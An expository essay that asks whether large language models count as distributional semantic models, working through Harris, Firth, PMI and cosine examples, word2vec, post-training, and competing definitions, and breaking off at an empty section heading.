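# Whether large language models are models of distributional semantics, and what follows for meaning

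## How meaning can be derived from use, and how language models are trained

Distributional semantics approaches meaning through the contexts in which people use words. Words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so a reader or a computer program can learn much about a word from the words around it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are first trained on a similar task, predicting each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. Many linguists and philosophers therefore regard them as the newest and largest distributional models. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues for a different account of meaning, but describes distributional semantics as the one most often attributed to language models.

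If language models are distributional models, then some old doubts about distributional models apply to them as well. Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. Developers optimise large language models to capture the statistics of text.
2. A model with that aim is a distributional semantic model, meaning one that represents the meaning of words by information drawn from the contexts in which they occur.
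3. Distributional semantic models capture graded similarity in meaning. They do not capture truth conditions (the circumstances in which a sentence would be true) or reference (the relation between an expression and the thing in the world that it stands for).
4. So large language models do not capture truth conditions or reference either.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out most of this argument in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?* in order to test it. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise, and the premises are open to different kinds of objection. The premise about what developers optimise for is a factual claim about engineering. Whether that makes a model distributional depends partly on how "distributional" is defined, which linguists disagree about. The claim that distributional models must miss truth and reference is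 about how much meaning anyone could recover from text.

### The distributional hypothesis

Someone who has never seen the word "scrumpy" can infer much of its meaning from three uses of it in the University of Cambridge's lecture *Distributional semantics*. One speaker found the scrumpy rather sharp and very strong, another mentions it as a famous local product that visitors could taste, and a third spent hours in the pub drinking it. It is evidently an alcoholic drink, probably a regional one (scrumpy is rough cider). The person making this inference has tasted other drinks, whereas a program with only text can at most place "scrumpy" close to "cider" and "ale".

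The American linguist Zellig Harris developed a method for this kind of inference. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) aimed to describe a whole language, from its sounds upward, by stating which parts occur with which others, without appealing to meaning. He defined an element's distribution as the sum of all its environments, where an environment is the other elements it occurs with, each in its position. He also noticed that not every adjective occurs with every noun, and wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

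Harris compared the words "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". As a collection of English sentences grows, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same environments. The exceptions are mostly sentences that contain both words, such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" shares some environments with "oculist" but not others, such as sentences about having one's eyes examined by the same person for twenty years. Harris took the amount of difference in environments to correspond roughly to the amount of difference in meaning.

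Harris was careful about how much he claimed for this method. He wrote that nobody can list all the environments of a word or fully define its meaning from them, but that a linguist can measure how far two words differ. Putting "lawyer" into a sentence about oculists might well produce a true sentence, but Harris was interested in how often people produce such sentences, not in whether they are true. The method had nothing to do with truth from the beginning, which is relevant when critics complain that its descendants cannot deal with truth. Harris never formulated the claim now called the "distributional hypothesis", as Lenci and Sahlgren point out in *Distributional Semantics* (2023). In their wording, the semantic similarity between two words is a function of the similarity of their linguistic contexts.

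The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". His view of meaning was broader than that of most people who quote him. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, reread his writings and found that the remark concerned collocation, the tendency of some words to appear together, which Firth counted as only one of several modes of meaning. He also wanted linguists to study the "context of situation", meaning who is speaking, what the people present are doing, the objects involved, and the effect of the words. His student T. F. Mitchell did this for the language of buying and selling in the markets of Cyrenaica, in what is now Libya, recording the place, the trades and the attitudes of the people bargaining. A collection of texts records which words appear near each other but leaves out nearly all of this context. Brunila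 and LaViolette conclude that current language technology follows Harris in spirit and takes only the slogan from Firth.

Firth had been reading Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the most famous statement of the link between meaning and use: "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". Wittgenstein offered this definition for a large class of cases, "though not for all", a qualification that people tend to drop. Lenci and Sahlgren read him more as attacking the idea that each word names some object than as proposing a theory of his own. Wittgenstein also counted what people do as part of use. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings a slab, an action that a transcript of the calls would leave out. So his passages on use lend distributional semantics some support, but less than the quotation alone suggests.

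Even when "use" means only the surrounding words, *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the hypothesis. In the weak form, a word's meaning correlates with its contexts because meaning, whatever it turns out to be, constrains where speakers put the word. Linguists can therefore treat contexts as evidence of meaning, and people with very different theories of meaning can accept this. Lenci's example is Beth Levin's work on English verbs, which groups verbs by the grammatical patterns they share and then looks for the element of meaning that explains each group.

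According to the strong form of the distributional hypothesis, a word's use shapes or constitutes its meaning. Lenci finds this version in the work of the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles, who proposed in 1991 that a speaker's representation of a word is an abstraction from all the contexts in which the speaker has encountered it. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) goes further, claiming that distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach.

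If a program had perfect knowledge of the contexts of every English word, the weak form would imply that it had excellent evidence about meaning, but would leave open whether anything in the program meant anything. Under the strong form, the program would already have at least part of what meaning consists in. Miller and Charles were writing about human memory, though, so applying their claim to a machine takes a further argument.

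### A small example with counts

We can turn contexts into numbers mostly by counting. Suppose someone counts how often each of four words appears in the same sentence as each of three context words in a collection of text. The counts below are invented.

| | eyes | court | fee | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oculist | 8 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| eye-doctor | 20 | 2 | 18 | 40 |
| lawyer | 2 | 18 | 12 | 32 |
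| judge | 2 | 27 | 11 | 40 |
| total | 32 | 48 | 48 | 128 |

Raw counts mislead, because common words occur near everything. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two items occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula for a word w and a context word c:

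PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

"Oculist" and "eyes" occur together in 8 of the 128 co-occurrences, a probability of 1/16. "Oculist" has a probability of 16/128, or 1/8, and "eyes" has 32/128, or 1/4, so chance alone would give 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32. The pair occurs twice as often as that, so its PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 2, which is 1. For "lawyer" and "eyes", the observed probability is 2/128, or 1/64, and chance would give 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The ratio is 1/4, so the PMI is −2. A PMI of zero means that two items occur together as often as chance predicts, as "lawyer" and "fee" do in this table.

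Each row is also a list of three numbers, or vector, which can be drawn as a point in space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A vector that represents a word is called an embedding. We can compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of their rows divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For "oculist" and "eye-doctor", the sum is 8×20 + 1×2 + 7×18 = 288. The lengths are √114 ≈ 10.68 and √728 ≈ 26.98, and their product is 288.1, so the cosine is almost exactly 1. This is true even though "eye-doctor" is two and a half times as frequent, because the cosine depends only on the arrows' directions. For "oculist" and "lawyer", the sum is 118 and the cosine is 0.51.

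That 0.51 looks rather high, and 84 of the 118 come from "fee", a word that goes with every profession. Replacing all the counts with PMI values lowers the cosine of "oculist" and "lawyer" to −0.61, while that of "oculist" and "eye-doctor" stays very close to 1. The cosines give a numerical measure of the similarity between environments, which Harris compared only roughly.

Real studies differ mainly in size. Martin Redington, Nick Chater and Steven Finch took 2.1 million words of speech addressed to children and looked at the 1,000 most common words. For each one, they counted how often each of 150 context words appeared one or two places to its left or right, which gave 600 numbers per word. According to a review by Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), also titled *Distributional Semantics*, when the researchers grouped words with similar vectors, the groups closely resembled nouns,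 verbs and the other word classes, even though the researchers had not supplied those classes.

### From counting to predicting

Researchers in the 1990s built the first influential models by counting. In latent semantic analysis, which Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais put forward as a theory of human word knowledge in 1997, the table has a row for every word and a column for every document. Linear algebra is then used to compress the columns to a few hundred at most, keeping the dimensions along which the words vary most, so two words can end up close together even if they never appeared in the same document. The model answered 64.4% of the synonym questions in a test of English as a foreign language, about as well as non-native applicants to universities in English-speaking countries. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, which does no explicit counting. A small neural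 network predicts a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and training adjusts the word's vector whenever the prediction is poor. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". The dimensions of these vectors do not correspond to particular context words as the columns of a count table do, but *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is evidence they still encode co-occurrence patterns. Language models also learn by predicting words, so people understandably see them as successors to these earlier models.

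### Truth conditions and the usual division of labour

Formal semantics descends from the logician Gottlob Frege and took much of its present shape from Richard Montague around 1970. In this tradition, the meaning of a sentence is its truth conditions. Someone who understands "It is snowing in Oslo" knows what the world would have to be like for the sentence to be true, even if they don't know whether it is snowing there. The philosopher David Lewis wrote, "Semantics with no treatment of truth-conditions is not semantics." He was criticizing theories that explain sentences by translating them into mental symbols, but Lenci observes that the objection also applies to Harris's method, which relates words only to other words.

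Consider the sentence "More than half of the balls are yellow". A formal semanticist takes the set of balls and the set of yellow things, counts the balls that belong to both sets, and divides by the number of balls. The sentence is true exactly when

|balls ∩ yellow| / |balls| > 1/2

If there are 500 balls and 234 are yellow, the proportion is 0.468 and the sentence is false. The rule works for any nouns and adjectives, including combinations that nobody has uttered. People can also use it to work out whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is, even when they have never seen the inference before. If more than half of the balls are yellow, and more than half of the balls are in the box, then at least one yellow ball is in the box, because two majorities of the same set must overlap.

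"Many of the balls are yellow" is harder. Zhang and colleagues give it the same form, a proportion that has to reach some threshold, but the meaning of "many" leaves the threshold open. Listeners set it using what they know about the objects, the language they have encountered before and the speaker's habits. What counts as "many" can differ between grains of sand and cars, for example. A distributional model seems well suited to words like this because it learns from how people use them, while logic seems better suited to "more than half".

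Linguists have generalised the contrast into a division of labour. Zhang and colleagues describe the conventional wisdom that distributional models are good at the meanings of individual words, especially where meaning is graded or shifts with context, while formal models are good at composition (how the meanings of the parts make up the meaning of a sentence) and at whatever depends on truth. Research programmes have tried to combine the two. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, adds grounded semantics, which ties words to perception and action. For example, his students know what "red" means but cannot define it, because they learned the word from red things.

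Lenci's article traces the low expectations of distributional models to weaknesses in composition, inference and reference. Landauer and Dumais had represented a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words. Addition ignores order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" had the same representation. Distance between vectors also cannot capture some inferences. "John drives a car" entails "John drives a vehicle" but not the reverse, yet the distance between "car" and "vehicle" is the same in both directions. To illustrate the problem of reference, Lenci imagines someone who has read many pages about aardvarks, and so has a rich representation of the word's contexts, but still could not pick out an aardvark at the zoo.

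Some of these objections have held up better than others. Lenci could already cite methods that distinguished the two dog sentences, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science now considers the problem of composition largely overcome by newer neural models, but it treats reference as unresolved. Lenci asked whether the weaknesses belonged to the models of the day or to distributional representation as such. The four-step argument works only if they belong to distributional representation as such. If latent semantic analysis failed at inference because it was small and crude, we can't infer that a far larger system with the same ancestry would fail too.

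### How developers train a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The units are strictly tokens, which are often fragments of words, but "word" is accurate enough for most purposes. Developers split text into these smaller, reusable pieces because a separate vector for each distinct word would make the vocabulary impractically large, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

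Suppose the text so far is "The oculist examined my". An untrained network spreads its probability more or less evenly over the vocabulary, while a half-trained one might give "eyes" a probability of one eighth. If the next word is "eyes", the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is 3 bits. At a probability of one half, it would be only 1 bit. The training procedure calculates which small change to each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers (weights) would have lowered the penalty, and makes those changes. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the possible continuations, and in that sense the training objective is to match the statistics of text. The procedure uses no labels for what words mean or which sentences are true.

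A language model resembles the table of counts, but it conditions on everything that came before, in order, while the table relates "oculist" to one context word at a time. After "I was short of money, so the oculist kindly waived her", the likely next word is "fee", and "eyes" would be absurd.

Word2vec stores one vector per word, so "mouse" has a single vector for both the animal and the computer device. A large language model also starts with a fixed vector for each token, but then passes these vectors through many layers, each of which revises a token's vector based on the tokens before it. The model therefore computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen give the example of "ape", which ends up with one vector in "the ape is eating the banana" and a different one in "the fighter went ape mode".

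Pretraining is training on next-word prediction over a large corpus, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) remarks that base models make "lousy conversationalists" despite their latent knowledge, and that the public cared little for GPT-3 until its fine-tuned version appeared as ChatGPT. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a chat model such as ChatGPT. Part of it is more next-word prediction, on examples of people following instructions well. In another part, human raters compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more probable. In a third, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as arithmetic or coding, and training reinforces whatever led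 to a correct result.

The claim that developers optimise language models to capture the statistics of text is therefore exactly right about base models but only partly right about chatbots. Preferences and checked answers are training signals that the corpus did not contain. A checker that rewards correct sums responds to whether an answer is true, and truth is one of the things that a distributional model supposedly cannot capture. Defenders of the argument can reply that post-training mostly brings out abilities stored in pretraining, or they can restrict the argument to base models. Either way, a chatbot's success at logic does not by itself show that text prediction was enough. The same success in a base model would be much stronger evidence, which is why Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds.

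## What counts as a distributional semantic model

Developers train base models to match the statistics of text. Whether that makes a base model a distributional semantic model depends on the definition of the term, which linguists have rarely made precise. Zhang and colleagues searched the standard surveys for a precise definition and mostly found loose descriptions, such as a model in which the statistical distribution of words in context "plays a key role". They remark that this wording could fit most computational models, depending on how one reads "statistical", "distribution" and "key role".

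In a 2026 entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computational linguist Gemma Boleda identifies three ingredients of distributional semantics. Philosophers and linguists contributed a theory connecting meaning with use. The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues contributed the vector space in 1957. Researchers in information retrieval, and later in cognitive science and computational linguistics, contributed methods for computing the vectors automatically from text. Each ingredient gives a different definition of "distributional", and a model can satisfy one definition without satisfying the others.

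### Three definitions

Under a definition based on training signal, a model is distributional if it learns only from the contexts in which people use words, regardless of how it works internally. A table of counts qualifies, and so can a neural network if nobody also supplied labels, such as a mark beside each true sentence.

A definition by representation requires a model to represent words internally as vectors. The more similar the contexts of two words are, the closer their vectors must be, as with "oculist" and "eye-doctor" in the table of counts.

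On a definition by theory, a distributional model has to embody the claim that use is meaning, which is the strong form of the distributional hypothesis. Grindrod (2024) proposes a test for this in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*. A system implements a theory of meaning when the objects, structures and processes in the theory correspond to ones in the system. For example, if a theory describes a store of word meanings and rules for combining them, a system implements it if one part works as the store and another as the rules. To implement a distributional theory, a system would have to use a record of a word's contexts wherever the theory uses the word's meaning.

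Word2vec satisfies the definitions by training signal and by representation, but other cases satisfy only one. Harris worked from contexts alone, but his method produced sets of interchangeable words rather than vectors. Osgood represented words as vectors, which he derived from people's ratings on scales such as good to bad, not from a corpus. Word2vec need not satisfy the definition by theory, because a linguist who accepts only the weak form of the hypothesis can build it, treating a word's contexts as evidence of its meaning without holding that use is meaning.

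### Which definitions language models meet

Base models count as distributional semantic models if the definition is based on training signal. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that because pretraining uses raw, unannotated text, the network has access only to the distribution of words. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, reach the same conclusion from the input format, a one-dimensional sequence of symbols. A text-trained model cannot perceive the shape of the letter c, for example, although it can learn the description "round like a circle, with a segment missing". Anything such a model learns must therefore be learnable from distribution, though of tokens rather than words. This reasoning is sound, but it identifies only the source of the information, and a network might build almost anything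 from it.

The evidence on representation is good for one part of the network, the fixed token vectors. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) took these vectors from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words. They grouped its 50,265 token vectors, each made up of 768 numbers, into 200 clusters by closeness. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly of symbols and word fragments, and listed 67 as clear cases of grouping by meaning. One cluster contained time zones, another family members, and another words to do with smell. Others contained words of similar form, such as those ending in "-ing". In a version of BERT, a similar model, Grindrod reports that the nearest neighbours of "horse" are "horses" (with a similarity of 0.68), "dog" (0.43) and "cattle" (0.38). "Bike" is also close (0.35), presumably because people ride both.

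These results support the definition by representation only indirectly. The researchers judged by eye whether neighbouring words had similar meanings, and did not measure how similar the words' contexts were in the training text. The vectors they examined are also a small part of RoBERTa, which has tens of millions of other parameters in its layers. Boleda's encyclopedia entry describes the fixed vectors as effectively the lexicon of a language model, and the whole model as a generalisation of distributional semantics that adds grammatical and reasoning abilities.

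Some of what the layers do looks unlike a comparison of distances. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, collects cases in which a small part of a network handles one piece of linguistic information almost like a switch. In a translation system, changing a single neuron's value turned the French for "supported" into the French for "supports". In a small version of GPT-2, researchers traced how the network completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some components detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the name that remains. This procedure does not depend on "Mary" lying near any other word in a vector space. Boleda calls such processing only "near-discrete" and admits the notion is fuzzy. One analysis of GPT-2 found that about 90% of its attention heads, the components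 that pass information between words, respond to several unrelated properties.

Whether language models meet the definition by theory depends on what one already believes about meaning. Grindrod assumes that a language model interprets sentences and that the vectors it computes for words in context are its interpretations, but grants that this is controversial. Even with this assumption, Grindrod finds that the network implements a new theory, in which each word has a standing meaning that every use modifies. Anyone who thinks that text could never supply meaning will reject both the assumption and the claim that the network implements any theory of meaning.

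These distinctions expose a weakness in the four-step argument. Base models clearly satisfy the definition by training signal, but some of the familiar complaints about distributional models concern representation. For example, the distance from "car" to "vehicle" equals the distance back, so distance alone cannot capture the fact that being a car entails being a vehicle but not the reverse. That does not limit a network that also copies, suppresses and compares. To extend the complaint to language models, a critic would have to show that no system could learn entailment from text, which is a far stronger claim. The definition by theory does not help the critic either, because someone who holds that use is meaning has little reason to concede that a perfect model of use would leave out part of meaning.

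### Features that might disqualify language models

Zhang and colleagues found written definitions little help, so they instead looked at the systems that linguists have accepted as distributional over the past thirty years and checked whether large language models have any feature that none of those systems has.

Distributional models have never been required to be small, but size would matter if a large enough network did something different in kind from a small one. In *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, Pavlick (2022) wrote that bigger models might succeed because they have better representations or merely because they have more room to memorise co-occurrence patterns. She added that nobody had run the controlled experiments needed to tell whether their representations differ fundamentally from those of smaller models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture,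 Training Data, and Scale* (2025) gives some evidence of continuity between small and large models. It compares language models with n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. During pretraining, every language model in the study went through phases of following n-gram statistics too closely, first for short sequences and then for longer ones, whatever its size, design or training data. This does not settle the matter, because two networks that develop alike can still end up with different abilities.

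Attention and depth are differences in internal design. In attention, the network replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of its own vector and those around it. Suppose "bank" has the vector (1, 1), "river" has (0, 2) and "savings" has (2, 0), where the first number relates to money and the second to water. With equal weights, "bank" becomes (0.5, 1.5) after "river" and (1.5, 0.5) after "savings". A real network first transforms the vectors, sets the weights by comparing them, and repeats the process many times; GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 attention heads. All these numbers come from training on text. Zhang and colleagues point out that the influential surveys define distributional models by how they learn, without limiting their internal mechanism. Linguists had also accepted distributional models that take account of word order and syntax.

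Pavlick sees a larger break between older and newer models. Older models built the meaning of a sentence from the bottom up, by applying an explicit rule to word vectors. Newer networks start with the sentence, and representations of words and grammar emerge from processing it. Pavlick calls the results "fundamentally new models" of word meaning and composition, but still describes them as deriving meaning from word co-occurrence. The two claims are consistent, because the definition by training signal allows great changes in how a model works as long as the source of its information stays the same.

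The change from counting to predicting cannot separate language models from their predecessors either, since word2vec also predicts, and linguists have long treated it as distributional. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, by Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa, draws the line in the wrong place by grouping word2vec with models that use explicit co-occurrence statistics and contrasting both with next-word prediction.

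According to Zhang and colleagues, instruction tuning (the part of post-training that uses examples of people following instructions) only changes which text a model learns from, and the choice of text cannot make a model non-distributional. They add that if one body of text made a model sensitive to truth conditions and another did not, this would be even more puzzling, since the difference would still come from the distribution of text.

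Human feedback is harder to accommodate. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* gives the penalty that the reward model has to minimise. For a prompt x, a preferred answer a and a less preferred answer b, it is

−ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the penalty is 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the penalty is 2.13. Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, while subtracting a cost for every departure from its earlier behaviour:

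average score − β × (distance from the earlier model)

The number β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the earlier model. With the standard measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's earlier probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the earlier model gave answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B a probability of 0.2, the scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.5. B's probability is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and after rescaling, A has 0.35 and B has 0.65. These new probabilities combine the earlier ones, which came from text, with a factor that came from people's preferences.

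Some researchers therefore argue that models with this training are no longer "text-only". Zhang and colleagues reply that distributional semantics was never limited to text. Linguists had accepted models that learn from images along with text, and the earliest discussions allowed for social and goal-oriented contexts. Pavlick agrees that in principle the contexts could be visual or emotional, but notes that in practice many authors use "distributional semantics" only for models of text.

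The reply keeps language models within the category but weakens the argument that they cannot capture truth or reference. That argument rests largely on the claim that distributional models have access only to words, so it loses much of its force if their contexts can also include photographs and people's goals and approval. If a critic uses the narrow sense of "context", chatbots fall outside the definition, and if the critic uses the wide sense, it is much less clear that distributional models have no contact with anything beyond words.

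### Tools and checked tasks

Zhang and colleagues would no longer count a language model as a distributional semantic model if it used a hidden calculator or ran Python code to judge whether 234 is more than half of 500. They could not rule this out for OpenAI's GPT models, because the company does not release them, but they observed that the open models in their quantifier experiment showed the same trend.

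Chatbots now use such tools openly. The language model writes a short program in its text, other software runs the program, and the output is added to the text that the model continues. Programmers wrote the rules that software uses to divide 234 by 500, and they did not derive them from the distribution of words. So the network and interpreter together are not distributional by training signal. The network alone may still be, if it learned to write programs from the code in its corpus. A test of what can be learned from text therefore has to switch the tools off, because a correct answer from the interpreter is not evidence of whether the network understands "more than half".

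The network is not purely distributional if its developers also trained it on tasks that a program checks. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this kind of reinforcement learning, but the calculation for human feedback also applies to it if developers keep the same penalty for departing from the earlier model. Let B be the correct answer to a sum and A a wrong one, and let a program that does the sum assign the score. B again rises from 0.2 to 0.65, but now the factor of 7.4 reflects whether the answer is right. The program is not a speaker, and its score depends on arithmetic rather than anyone's habits of speech. Human approval and disapproval, by contrast, arguably belong to the use of language, since people react to each other's remarks all the time.

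A reward cannot promote an answer that the model would never have produced, so the reply that post-training only brings out abilities stored in pretraining is fair for a single round of training. Over many rounds, however, training can make useful steps more and more common, until the model regularly produces combinations of steps that were extremely rare at the beginning. An ability that arises this way may owe as much to the checker as to the corpus, and no general formula can divide the credit between them.

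### Whether the definition excludes anything

If nearly every computational model is distributional, we learn almost nothing by calling language models distributional. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this when they describe the usual definitions as flexible enough to fit many if not most models. That flexibility comes largely from the wide sense of "context". If contexts are limited to text, the definition by training signal excludes many models. These include grammars in Montague's tradition, whose rules linguists write by hand, and InferSent, a network described by Pavlick whose developers trained it to judge whether one sentence entails another. The definition also excludes chatbots whose training included human preferences.

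Timothee Mickus, a computational linguist at the University of Helsinki, has tried to state the definition formally, in a paper for the Society for Computation in Linguistics. Mickus (2024), in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*, observes that researchers who extend distributional semantics usually borrow from more formal theories and seldom formalise the distributional method itself. Mickus counts a system as a distributional model if it meets three criteria:

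- Given a context c, it produces a probability p(t | c) for each term t.
- It derives these probabilities from a corpus.
- The probabilities also apply to text outside that corpus.

A good model should spread most of its probability over the days of the week when filling the blank in "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM". Linguists call the relation between words that compete for the same position paradigmatic. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition*, illustrate it with "brown" and "blue" in "she has brown eyes" and "he has blue eyes". Mickus argues that any model meeting the criteria is a model of this relation, except that words belong to a set of competing words by degree.

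The criteria do not mention vectors, which Mickus regards as convenient for distributional analysis but not essential. Mickus also considers requiring that the context exclude the term itself, since otherwise the model could give that term a probability of 1. This would rule out models that use whole documents as contexts, including latent semantic analysis, which most linguists would call a textbook example of a distributional semantic model. The requirement that probabilities apply to new text departs from Harris, who described a given corpus. The table compares these results with the definitions by training signal and by representation, taking "context" to mean text.

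| | Learns only from contexts of use | Closeness mirrors similarity of context | Meets the criteria of Mickus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's sets of interchangeable words | yes | no vectors | no, tied to its corpus |
| Latent semantic analysis | yes | yes | only without the further criterion |
| Word2vec | yes | yes | yes |
| Base language model | yes | in its fixed word vectors | yes |
| Chatbot after human feedback | no | in its fixed word vectors | partly, since some of its training is not from a corpus |

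The table applies the criteria to chatbots more strictly than Mickus does. Mickus only remarks in a footnote that models trained with human feedback are "conspicuously absent" from the list of systems with this kind of objective.

Mickus checked the account with small models trained on 20 million sentences, half from Wikipedia and half from books. Each model had to fill a gap in a sentence, and Mickus kept as many of its most likely candidates as were needed to include the original word 80% of the time. A model with access to word order needed about 42 candidates on average, one without it needed 285, and word2vec needed more than 26,000, over a quarter of the vocabulary. With word order, 84% to 87% of the candidates were the same part of speech as the original word, compared with 60% to 61% for word2vec and 47% for the vocabulary as a whole. This test was lenient, since it accepted any part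 of speech that a dictionary lists for a word. Still, the results show that models meeting the criteria can differ greatly in quality, so calling a model distributional predicts little about its performance.

The experiment tested grammar more than meaning, and none of the three criteria mentions meaning. Mickus had raised this problem in an earlier talk, *Distributional, yes—but semantics?* (2023), asking whether a system needs any semantics to model the probability of a word in context. One example was a network that writes dictionary definitions. In a sample of 800 of its definitions, 36.5% exploited the form of the word, as in "clacky: Resembling or characteristic of clacking". The other definitions tended to be less fluent and less accurate. Mickus concluded that a system can partly solve some semantic tasks without semantics.

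Matching the statistics of text may therefore make a model distributional without making it a model of meaning. The four-step argument skips this distinction. Evidence about the internals of language models, such as the clusters in RoBERTa, partly fills the gap between the two, but training alone does not. Cavazza (2025), in *Large Language Models Preserve Semantic Isotopies in Story Continuations*, extends the link that Mickus draws with structural linguistics to the meaning of whole texts, and finds that language models preserve a story's recurring threads of meaning when they continue it.

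### Whether another theory fits better

Arai and Tsugawa recommend replacing distributional semantics with inferential semantics, which explains an expression's meaning by its role in reasoning. They point to a report that arithmetic on word vectors, such as the calculation that leads from "king" to "queen", is less accurate in newer models, whose vectors change with context, than in older ones with fixed vectors. They also find distributional semantics philosophically thin. It equates a word's meaning with its distribution, but in their view it doesn't assign meanings to particular expressions and does little to explain what follows from equating the two. They fear that relying on it alone encourages people to dismiss language models as mere transformations of vectors.

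The result about "king" and "queen" is a problem for the definition by representation, and the charge of thinness for the definition by theory, but neither affects the definition by training signal. A network could learn only from the distribution of text and still end up with something that inferential semantics describes better, because text records a lot of human reasoning. Arai and Tsugawa allow for this when they write that one could view their proposal as an extension of distributional semantics, and that the choice between the two descriptions is not their main concern.

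## How predicting the next word stores co-occurrence statistics

For small models, researchers can calculate what a network learns from text, because the corpus and the training objective together determine which vectors minimize the training loss. These vectors form a compressed table of co-occurrence statistics, similar to the tables linguists used to compile by counting. This result is best established for word2vec. Extending it to large language models requires assumptions that real networks do not satisfy, so the argument for those models relies partly on mathematics and partly on measurements of trained models.

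### Word2vec and PMI

The popular version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word two vectors. The vector w represents it as the word in question, and c represents it as a context, meaning a neighbour of some other word. During training, the network learns to distinguish real word-context pairs, which come from the corpus, from fake ones. For every real pair, the program makes k fake pairs by keeping the word and drawing contexts at random, common ones more often than rare ones. The network estimates the probability that a pair is real as σ(w · c), where w · c is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

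"Oculist" and "eyes" occurred together 8 times in the invented table of 128 co-occurrences. "Oculist" occurred 16 times in all, and a random draw picks "eyes" a quarter of the time, so with k = 1 the program makes about 4 fake pairs of "oculist" and "eyes". The network is therefore trained on the pair about 12 times, 8 of them real. Its best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 2/3, which requires w · c to be ln 2, or 0.69. With k = 5 there are about 20 fake pairs, so the best estimate falls to 8/28 and w · c has to be ln(8/20), or −0.92, which is lower by ln 5.

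The same thing happens for every pair, as Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved in 2014. Write #(w, c) for the number of times a word and a context occur together, #(w) and #(c) for their separate totals, N for the number of pairs in the corpus, and x for w · c. The part of the training objective that depends on this pair is

#(w, c) × ln σ(x) + k × [#(w) × #(c) / N] × ln σ(−x)

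The first term rewards high estimates for real pairs, and the second rewards low estimates for fake ones. The sum is highest where its slope is zero:

#(w, c) × σ(−x) = k × [#(w) × #(c) / N] × σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, this gives e^x = [#(w, c) × N] / [#(w) × #(c)] × 1/k, and taking logarithms gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

The PMI here uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. If word2vec reached the optimum of its objective, we could calculate the PMI of every pair from its vectors and get the same values as by counting, even though the objective has no PMI term and the program never compiles a co-occurrence table.

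The derivation assumes that training can set each product w · c independently of the others. This is possible only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the entire table, but word2vec's vectors usually have a few hundred entries for a vocabulary of many thousands of words. Also, most pairs of words never occur together in a given corpus, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reproduce.

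Levy and Goldberg measured how far real training falls short of the optimum. They trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia with k = 1. The objective was 31.4% away from its optimum with 100 entries per vector, and 7.4% away with 1,000. A table they built by counting, keeping only the positive PMI values, came within 0.0001% of the optimum. The table and word2vec did about equally well at judging which words are similar, but on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the table scored 44.5% and word2vec scored 59%. Since the table did worse, word2vec's success with analogies cannot come from reproducing the PMI table accurately, and the compression seems to help.

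### What the compressed vectors keep

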